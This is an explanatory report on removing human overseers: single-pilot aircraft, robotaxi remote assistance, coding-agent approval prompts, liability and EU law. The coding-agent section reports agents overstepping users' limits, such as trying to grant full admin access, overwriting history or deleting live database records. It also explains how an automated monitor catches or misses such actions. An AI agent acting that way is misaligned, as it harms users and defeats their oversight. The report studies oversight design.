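*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes tests in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. In one scenario, a passenger fell ill on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires and got steadily worse. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed. The captain left the simulator for a briefing room or the coffee bar and came back about two minutes after the lone pilot called for help. To simulate grogginess after sleep, the captain wasn't allowed to act or join in decisions for the next 15 minutes.

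Pilots who called for help early in the medical scenario had a lighter workload than those who waited. One pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the captain returned and they reviewed the decision together. Many crews found it hard to obey the 15-minute rule, and a captain who walks into an emergency is unlikely to wait out the 15 minutes.

The other experiment, in an A320 simulator, looked at fatigue and boredom. Workload during the solo period was comfortable or lower, but 80% of crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did normally, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. The experiments had few participants, so they are better for finding problems than for measuring how often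 they would occur.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) combine this work to assess the whole idea in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. They conclude that, for several reasons, equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

Pilot incapacitation is the clearest reason to keep a second pilot. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no instrument that could detect this as well as a person. Eye-trackers may not work well with sunglasses or in poor light, and a system that monitors for strange commands cannot detect incapacitation during cruise, when the pilot has no commands to give. Cabin crew could check every 15 minutes, but they would discover a sudden collapse after seven and a half minutes on average, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

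Fatigue affects both pilots. The one flying has little to do and nobody to talk to, while the one resting may need up to 35 minutes to become fully alert after waking. But if the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot would typically have only 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask before losing the ability to act sensibly. The solo period could also last two and a half hours, and healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours.

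Rutten and colleagues found no full substitute for cross-checking. Software can check predictable steps, such as whether a pilot has entered a figure correctly. It can't yet check every judgement, such as which airport to choose when the weather is poor and a passenger is seriously ill. A lone pilot would have to check his own judgements, and someone who has misunderstood a situation will often misunderstand it again.

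The manufacturers didn't give the researchers details of the systems they were developing, so the study lists what the manufacturers still have to prove but doesn't show that reduced crews are dangerous. Pilots already fly alone for short periods when a colleague goes to the toilet or takes a permitted nap of up to 45 minutes. The conclusions are the contractors' own, not a ruling by EASA, which commissioned the study to inform its rule-making.

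The burden of proof also differed from 1981. The American task force could examine years of two-person flights, and it asked whether safety justified adding a third crew member, so uncertainty counted against the addition. The European researchers had no comparable record of large jets flown by one pilot. They asked whether anyone could show that removing the second pilot was harmless, and uncertainty therefore favoured keeping two.

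### Who could be replaced

The jobs that disappeared involved either passing on information or watching for a short list of known dangers. Navigators worked out the aircraft's position, which an instrument could later display. Elevator attendants watched for passengers caught in the doors, which a door edge could also detect. But the second pilot has to notice failures that nobody can fully list in advance, such as a colleague becoming confused, two instruments disagreeing, or a sensible procedure not suiting the situation.

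Whether the work can wait also matters, as it does when an automated checker breaks down. An elevator can stop when it detects a fault, so a person reachable by telephone was enough to replace the attendant. An aircraft over the Atlantic has to keep flying, so someone on board must be ready to take over within seconds or minutes.

Union power and legal rules delayed the removals but didn't give the extra person anything useful to do. The engineer in the DC-6's folding seat satisfied a regulation, and the featherbird prevented a strike. United's third crew member lasted more than a decade in the 737, but his job was hard to defend once a task force looked for evidence that he made flights safer.

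Much of the second pilot's job is to catch the first pilot's mistakes, and that work would disappear if the aircraft needed no pilot. A single pilot, with no one to catch mistakes, might therefore be more dangerous than either two pilots or a fully capable machine. If so, both pilots could keep their jobs for a long time and then lose them together.

The packaging clerk resembles both the attendant and the pilot. An agent that detects a problem with a payment can usually stop and call someone, as an elevator does. But an agent that has misread a contract may not detect the error, and then it won't stop. The clerk is easy to replace with a person on call if the agent reliably detects its own mistakes, and much harder if it doesn't.

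## Safety drivers and action approvers: two oversight roles being removed now

Elevators could run without attendants because they detected their own faults and a person could handle other problems by telephone. Robotaxi companies and makers of coding agents are now trying a similar arrangement. They have removed people who watched or approved a machine's actions, and they rely on fewer people, or less of each person's time, to help when the machine signals a problem.

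### What the safety driver did

A safety driver sat behind the wheel of a self-driving car, watched the road and took over when the software made a mistake. She was on the loop, so she could brake for a hazard the software had missed without waiting for an alert. But she could also get bored, like anyone who watches a fairly reliable machine. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at her phone.

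Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Dimauro (2026) reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that the company had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. In California alone, Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

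Tesla is well behind Waymo. Its service in Austin, Texas, began in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. In August 2026, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the cars there seemed to be running without that employee. Tesla announced on September 3 that its fleet had passed one million unsupervised miles, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. Waymo's cars were already driving that far every two days in February.

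### The evidence for removing her

Waymo's main evidence is its crash record. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports the company's claim that its cars have 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers. Waymo compiled the data itself, and some safety advocates call it incomplete, but a gap that large is still good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers.

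The 92% figure is much weaker evidence about the value of a safety driver. To measure that, Waymo would have to compare its driverless cars with the same cars carrying an alert person at the wheel. Suppose ordinary drivers would have had 100 serious crashes and the driverless cars had eight. A safety driver might have prevented three of the eight, or caused two more by grabbing the wheel at the wrong moment, but the figure would still be 92%. Nobody could have had this evidence when the first safety drivers left, because it depends on miles driven without them.

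The simpler reason for removing the safety driver is cost. A safety driver probably costs about as much to employ as a taxi driver, so a robotaxi that keeps one saves nothing on labour.

Tesla had far less evidence. In July 2026 its head of AI cited 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). American drivers have about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. A fleet with the same crash rate would have a 47% chance of driving 380,000 miles without a police-reported crash, so Tesla's record is weak evidence that its fleet is safer than average. It is almost no evidence about deaths, which occur about once every 80 million miles.

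### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

A remote assistant, who sits in an operations centre and answers requests from many cars, replaces the safety driver. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 cars that drove four million miles and gave 400,000 rides a week. The company had previously kept such numbers confidential, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*.

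That is about 43 cars per assistant, but this ratio overstates the number of drivers each assistant replaced, because some of the cars are always parked or charging. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or one hour for about every 340 miles the cars drive. At an average of 15 miles an hour, a driver would need 23 hours to cover that distance. By this rough measure, each assistant replaced about 23 drivers. Waymo also employs mechanics, cleaners and depot staff, though an ordinary taxi fleet needs many of those too.

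Chinese companies started with far fewer cars per remote operator. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* explains that regulators there long required about one operator for every three cars, partly because they worried about taxi drivers' jobs. They have since loosened the rule, and the robotaxi company Pony.ai had reached one operator for every 20 cars by early 2025.

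Companies still keep secret how often their cars need help. Senator Ed Markey asked seven of them in February 2026, and his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven refused to answer. Waymo's staffing limits help to an average of at most 106 seconds per ride (11,760 hours spread over 400,000 rides), including the time assistants spend waiting. The true figure is probably far lower. Waymo told Markey that an exchange typically lasts seconds, that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone replies, and that requests per mile have been falling.

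### Context, permission or control

The companies' letters to Markey describe what remote staff may do. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has retrained some of its former vehicle operators as remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares Aurora's remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truckers, and gives an unusual road closure as an example of when a truck might need remote help.

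| Company | What remote staff can do | Main function |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions about a scene, check whether a car is empty or clean, suggest a path around an obstacle | Context |
| Aurora | Give a truck information or advice | Context |
| Zoox | Assess a scene or suggest a path | Context |
| May Mobility | Suggest a choice, or approve one that takes the car outside its pre-approved behaviour | Permission |
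| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path, and drive it at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Context and some control |

Remote staff therefore mostly supply context, a function that direct access was supposed to make unnecessary. They can see little that the car's cameras don't capture, so their contribution is to interpret the scene. They also have less authority than safety drivers, who could overrule the car. A Waymo, Aurora or Zoox vehicle can reject a remote assistant's suggestion.

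Tesla is the exception, as it told the senator in its letter that staff may take direct control of a car, but only after every other measure has failed and the car is stationary or nearly so. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February had used it only in training.

Remote staff also handle emergencies. When a Waymo car hit and slightly injured a student in Santa Monica, California, an assistant in Michigan rang 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

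Markey's office worries about communication delays, particularly for Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who make up half of its assistants. A message takes a median of 250 milliseconds to travel between them and a car, compared with 150 for staff in the United States. The extra tenth of a second would matter if the assistants were steering, but it matters little for advice because they take seconds to look at the scene and reply.

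### Three ways the arrangement has failed

One person can serve 43 cars only if the cars need help at different times. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the spike in requests caused a backlog, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. If 70 people each take 30 seconds per answer, they clear 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars ask for help at once, the last one waits about seven minutes.

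Waymo began sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross intersections with fewer human confirmations. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when the service was new, and it did not promise more staff to handle them.

A remote assistant can also give the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that correctly stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", so the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Markey's office asks whether the assistant held an American driving licence, but the assistant was in Michigan, and only Waymo's overseas staff are allowed foreign licences.

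The incident weakens the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. It also counts against giving humans more control, because the car would have done better by waiting. But one case can't show whether humans or the cars are more reliable around school buses. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and a month earlier Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars for a software update after other Waymo cars had passed stopped buses.

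The most serious weakness is that a car may not call for help at all. In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on Route 101 near San Francisco. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. After the November incident, it barred Waymo from freeways until the company corrects the problem. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city.

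A safety driver would probably have seen the cones and braked. A remote assistant who waits for requests can't help if the car's software doesn't detect a problem. Waymo could have people watch the cars continuously, but then each person could cover far fewer of them. The crash record suggests that such failures are rare enough for the cars to remain safer than human drivers overall, but the risk to road crews could still be high if the failures are concentrated in construction zones.

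### Laws that would keep a person in the vehicle

Some legislators and unions want a human operator on board. In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills, supported by the Teamsters union, that would have required a trained person in every self-driving vehicle weighing more than about 10,000 pounds. That threshold covers heavy trucks but not robotaxis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills. In 2023 he argued that the DMV already had the powers it needed.

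A person in the cab could deal with unexpected traffic cones, so the requirement has a better safety case than the folding seat in the DC-6 did. But it would remove most of the saving from a driverless truck, and the operator would get as bored as a safety driver. The unions also have jobs to protect, and a rule written to protect jobs would look much the same.

Other proposals would regulate remote staff. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has urged federal safety officials to investigate them, and his office found no federal standards for the work. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that the engineering professor Missy Cummings also called for regulation after the San Francisco power cut. Rules on licences, training and response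 times would make remote assistance safer but protect few jobs. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles needs 1,000 people on duty if the law requires one in each vehicle, 333 under China's old ratio, and 23 under Waymo's.

### The permission prompt

Coding agents had stricter oversight than robotaxis, at least in principle. By default, Claude Code showed the user each command it proposed to run and each file it proposed to change, then waited for approval. A user might make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

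Few of these approvals were real decisions. Users approved 93% of the prompts when Anthropic introduced an automated check in March 2026, and 97% by August. Many had stopped approving each action individually. Anthropic reports that by June half of the active users of its command-line version had written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and these rules were often broad enough to cover almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

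Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the automated check works. The agent may read files and edit those in its own project without review, since the user can undo such edits. Other actions, such as running a command or contacting an outside service, go to a separate AI model. That model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons at greater length only about the actions it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's own explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

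When the check blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to decide. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the check stopped the agent from granting full administrative control.

In early tests the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up" a set of proposed changes may not mean that the agent can overwrite their history.

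On August 14 the check became the default for new sessions on several plans, and in late October Anthropic began extending it to most of its apps. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a similar change by a rival, whose coding tool Cursor now uses an automated check by default for new users. Cursor's check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats.

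### People against the automated check

Anthropic's strongest evidence is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew it only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check. The remaining cells in the table are calculated from the published totals.

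| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check stopped 89%. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but it may instead be that testers who clicked through without reading reached their fiftieth prompt sooner.

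Adding human review to the check would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they were least useful where the company needed them most. Six refusals are too few for a precise estimate, but nothing suggests that people were catching a different kind of error.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits commercially if users let its agents run for longer. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and an engineer who sees a command that would delete her own database has more reason to stop and read it than someone paid to complete a task in a test environment. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Real users might do two or three times better than 13.6% and still do far worse than the check.

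The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

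These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often serious harm occurs in ordinary use. Users also chose which mode to work in. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviews an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who turns the check off and approves each step himself when he works on live systems. If many people do the same, manual sessions will have more serious accidents simply because they involve more dangerous work.

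Anthropic has since strengthened the check, chiefly by giving it more context. It now takes into account, for example, whether code is about to go to a private or a public repository, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Such facts can determine whether a command is routine or disastrous. A user could often have found them out too, but the prompt showed her only the command, so she would have had to look them up herself.

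### What people still decide

Users still review plans for whole tasks, and reject 39% of them. Vorwerck's interviews suggest that some users also still review what agents send to other people. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses the check for all his coding, but when an agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each comment before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set the check never to approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

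People also review the finished work. The Nuro engineer left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. A reviewer can reject bad code the next day but can't recall any data the agent sent out overnight. So reviewing the finished work is a good substitute for approving each step only if something else stops irreversible actions along the way.

### Who was replaced

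| | Robotaxis | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| What companies removed | Constant watching, with instant control | Approval of each action, by default |
| What software took over | Driving and deciding when to call for help | Checking actions and deciding when to call the user |
| What people still do | Answer requests and handle emergencies | Review plans, exceptions, high-stakes changes and finished work |
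| Work per remaining overseer | About 43 cars, or 23 drivers' hours at the wheel | Three or four sessions at once for one engineer |

Safety driving was a separate job, and one remote assistant now covers the driving hours of about 23 safety drivers. The person who approved an agent's commands was usually the programmer who had given it the task, so removing the approval prompts freed part of the programmer's day without eliminating a job. The Nuro engineer runs three or four sessions at once, work that would once have needed three or four people to approve commands. Whether Nuro ends up with fewer engineers depends on how much more software it wants.

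Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, according to Vorwerck. The engineer could supervise far more than four sessions if interruptions were his only limit. Planning the work and reading the results probably take up most of his attention now, and removing the prompts doesn't make either faster.

The two changes also happened at different speeds. Waymo spent years building a record and needs a state permit to carry passengers in California, which the DMV can restrict within days. Anthropic announced its new default on August 7 and introduced it a week later. A company that distrusts the check can turn it off for all its staff with one setting, while a construction worker on Route 101 can't opt out of being near the cars and depends on the DMV.

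## Liability, law and labour agreements: what keeps or removes the human

Robotaxi companies and Anthropic removed overseers after weighing their own costs against the risks. Courts, insurers, legislators and unions can change that calculation, and some of them can keep a person in place even when the company would choose not to.

### The retention condition

A company has a financial reason to keep an overseer if, for each action she reviews,

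cost of review + cost of delay < s × p × q × L + R

Here p is the residual error rate, q is the share of errors she catches, L is the loss from an error, and s is the share of that loss that falls on the company. R is what her signature is worth even if she finds nothing, because a law, an insurer or a customer requires it. The cost of review includes the good actions she blocks by mistake.

The better agent makes errors in 1% of payments. The packaging clerk catches three-quarters of these errors and saves $500 each time. The company bears the whole loss, so s is 1. Before counting delay, her check is worth $3.75 per payment and costs $4, so any R above 25 cents would save her job. If suppliers take 2% off for same-day payment, and waiting for her loses that discount on one $8,000 invoice in fifty, delay adds an average of $3.20 per payment to the cost.

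The share of the loss that the company bears, s, can matter more than anything else in the formula. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed actions, review after the AI gained direct access broke even at a loss of 1,047 units per harmful action if the company bore all of it. If the company bears only a tenth, the break-even loss rises to 1,047 ÷ 0.1, or 10,470 units.

When the cost of a harmful action falls between those two figures, the reviewer is worth keeping for everyone combined but not for her employer. Suppose the action costs 5,000 units. Her work costs 1,047 and prevents one such action, a net gain of 3,953. But the company saves only 500 of the 5,000, so it drops her, and other people lose the remaining 4,500.

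A government can close this gap by raising s, for instance by making the company pay for harm to others, or by raising R, for instance by requiring a signature. A higher s makes every error the clerk catches more valuable to the company, but R is the same whether or not she checks carefully before signing. Suppose R is $5 and approving an invoice without reading it costs 10 cents. That approval earns the company $4.90. A proper check earns it $5 plus $3.75 minus $4, or $4.75, so the company does better if the clerk doesn't read the invoice.

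### Someone to blame

A signature can also be valuable because it gives people someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator protects the technology instead, because the nearest person takes the blame for a failure that she could barely control.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. In the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they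 stalled the aircraft. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

Rules can also leave the human to blame. Elish explains that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met the standard, so the failure is treated as the pilot's.

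The Uber crash in Tempe shows how legal blame can fall on the overseer. Investigators found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking at her phone, so some blame was justified, but it was lopsided because Uber had given a bored person sole responsibility for catching the software's mistakes.

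Not every operator becomes a crumple zone, blamed for the machine's failure. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses while its screen showed the technicians that it had delivered nothing. Newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer by the time the story came out. Operators seem to be blamed only if they look as though they could have prevented the harm, and having an approval button makes them look that way.

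Elish writes about public perceptions, not legal liability, but recent experiments suggest the two may be connected. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) finds that when a person and an AI system share responsibility for a mistake, people shift responsibility towards the person because they doubt that the AI acts for itself. Earlier research found that people readily blame AI, so the effect may depend on whether there is a human teammate to blame instead.

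*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked mock jurors to divide fault for harm involving generative AI. In the first phase, only about a quarter of the 389 usable responses assigned any fault to the AI system. When the AI was excluded in the second phase, its share of the fault tended to move to the victim or the user, even after adjusting for proportional rescaling. For example, if a juror had given the AI 20%, its maker 40% and the user 40%, rescaling alone would split the fault evenly between the maker and the user, but the user would tend to get more than half.

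Shifting blame to the user saves a vendor money. Suppose one action in a million leads to a $1 million claim, and an approval click moves half of the blame to the user. Each click then saves the vendor 50 cents on average, and the vendor doesn't pay for the user's time. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous combination of medicines, where the nurse who has become the human in the loop takes the blame for missing it. This liability preserves her role but lowers s for the hospital and the vendor, so they have less reason to give her time to check.

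### What courts have done

American courts have not settled how to divide liability between overseers and the makers of AI systems, but three decisions from 2025 show how rulings can change the incentives.

In August a Miami jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla for a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed a woman while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. Although the driver bore most of the blame, Tesla was still liable for about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

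In February a federal judge in Minnesota let part of a lawsuit against the health insurer UnitedHealth go ahead. Patients and their families allege that the company used an algorithm in place of doctors to cut off care for elderly people, and the company denies it. The judge allowed the contract claims because the insurer's documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. If the claims succeed, companies that advertise human review will have to provide it or stop advertising it.

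In July a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case because their filings cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Only one of them had used ChatGPT, but the court also punished the other two for putting their names to work they hadn't checked. Penalizing careless signatures corrects the weakness of R, because a signature is then valuable only if somebody has read the document. The penalty works well here because opposing lawyers look up the citations and have every reason to report a false one, whereas nobody has a similar reason to audit a clerk's approvals.

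### What insurers have done

Until recently, ordinary business insurance policies covered many losses from AI because nothing in the policies excluded them. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms that most American general-liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI.

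Insurers worry that AI repeats its errors. Lyons imagines a badly calibrated inspection system that passes an entire defective production run, so one mistake leads to thousands of identical claims. An inattentive human inspector might let through a few bad units before somebody noticed.

Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that the exclusion was on thousands of policies by September. The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" exclusion for professional liability and for claims against company directors, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). It applies even when a policyholder fails to spot AI-generated content from someone else.

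A company can't necessarily avoid these exclusions by having a person approve the AI's output, since the harm may still arise out of AI, so the exclusions do little to raise R. They raise s, because a company that would have passed a $1 million injury claim to its insurer now has to pay it. The company then has more reason to pay for careful checking, or to stop using AI for dangerous work. This incentive no longer applies if the claim would bankrupt the company, because it can't lose more than it has.

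An insurer could raise R by making human review a condition of cover. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* quotes a specialist who is starting to see insurers look for human-in-the-loop requirements, though he couldn't confirm that AI governance is a standard test for getting cover. Insurers would be better placed than most regulators to ask for real checking, because they pay for the errors that reviewers miss. An insurer could require a company to plant false invoices and report how many its clerks catch, then lower the premium if the clerks do well.

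Such policies are hard to price. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li points out that agents leave sparse records of what they did and may behave differently each time. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* predicts that companies will blame an agent's developer, and that developers will reply that the customer set it up wrongly.

Insurers are still undecided about AI. Most remain silent on it, Rosanes (2026) reported in September in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. In October the head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. In its July article, Insurance Journal found no leading court case on how to read the exclusions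 and cited a study by the broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025. But patent, copyright and privacy claims were prominent among those lawsuits, so the increase is weak evidence about claims involving overseers who miss errors.

### Promising to pay

Customers may also keep overseers employed, if they can tell which firms have skilled staff. AI makes this harder because structural engineers who can't catch a wrong calculation can now deliver reports as polished as those from engineers who can. Bauer studies whether a firm's promise to pay for its mistakes can show customers that its staff are skilled. Skilled staff will catch some of the AI's errors, so the promise costs their firm less than it would a rival whose staff approve the AI's work without checking it.

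Contract law limits such promises. Suppose a client would lose $10,000 from a bad calculation but could prove fault in court only half the time. The firm would have to promise $20,000 to compensate the client fully on average. British and American courts may treat agreed damages far above the real loss as a penalty and refuse to enforce them. Bauer compares five occupations under British and American law and finds that a large enough promise is possible in only two of the ten combinations, British software development and British auditing. These results illustrate a model and don't measure what courts do. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, suggests companies could instead keep better records, which make fault easier to prove.

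Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* reports that Christian Catalini, whose model of verification costs appeared earlier, expects companies to profit from accepting liability for AI's work, which he calls "liability as a service". Because this would reward reliable results whoever produces them, it is a better incentive than a required signature, but it offers human checkers no lasting protection. A firm whose AI rarely fails can accept liability without employing anyone to check the work.

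### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law that requires human oversight. Under Article 14, developers must build "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

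These rules generally don't require a person to approve each decision, so a company could comply with a human on the loop. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the Act allows exceptions for police and border authorities. The high-risk list includes recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, but probably not an agent that pays packaging suppliers.

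The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) describes an amendment that postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Nobody can yet measure whether Article 14 improves oversight, and companies have more time to cut human staff before they must show that the remaining staff are competent.

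In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody has explained exactly how companies should comply or who the overseer should be. She writes that some firms dismissed experienced staff to pay for AI, then hired them back as contractors, often at higher rates, to supervise it. She also cites a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the grading. Making sure that overseers use their own judgement is much harder than requiring them to be present.

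Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The main exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. When the exception is for a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

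The word "solely" could have let companies avoid the rule by adding a clerk who always agreed with the machine. In 2023 the EU's highest court made that harder by ruling that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Britain has since moved the other way. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows automated decisions in more situations, as long as people can ask for human intervention afterwards. In those situations, a person reviews only the few decisions that somebody disputes, instead of checking every decision before it takes effect.

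### Green's criticism

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some protected officials' discretion to overrule an algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that all three approaches rely on. Officials struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and they often make the result worse when they overrule it. He adds that the policies make flawed algorithms look safe, which leads governments to adopt tools they should have rejected.

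The earlier evidence on bail judges and on testers approving a coding agent's commands supports his first claim. The second is harder to test, because testing it would require knowing which algorithms governments would have rejected if they could not promise human oversight.

Green wants a government agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the tool is suitable and that evidence supports the proposed oversight. The public should then be able to review and approve the plan. If the oversight doesn't work, the agency may have to do without the algorithm. Green doesn't conclude that governments should keep the algorithm and remove the person.

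One reply is that oversight fails when it is badly designed and might work if designed better. Crootof and colleagues, whose list of nine human roles appeared at the start, want the law to regulate the person and machine as one system and specify what the person is there to do. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad motives, and proposes supervising them through measures such as limited terms and collective decisions. These proposals are compatible with Green's demand for evidence, but they make review more expensive, so a company will adopt them only if the law requires them or errors are expensive.

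Another reply is that review on request differs from oversight of every decision. People who appeal bring facts that the system didn't have and point to the part they think is wrong, so the reviewer doesn't have to find a rare error in a long queue. The health-policy organisation KFF found that patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of the care requests that private Medicare plans in the US denied in 2023. The plans at least partly reversed about 82% of the denials that were appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and software didn't make all of the original decisions. Even so, the figures show that review on request can change many outcomes, but that it misses most denials because few are appealed.

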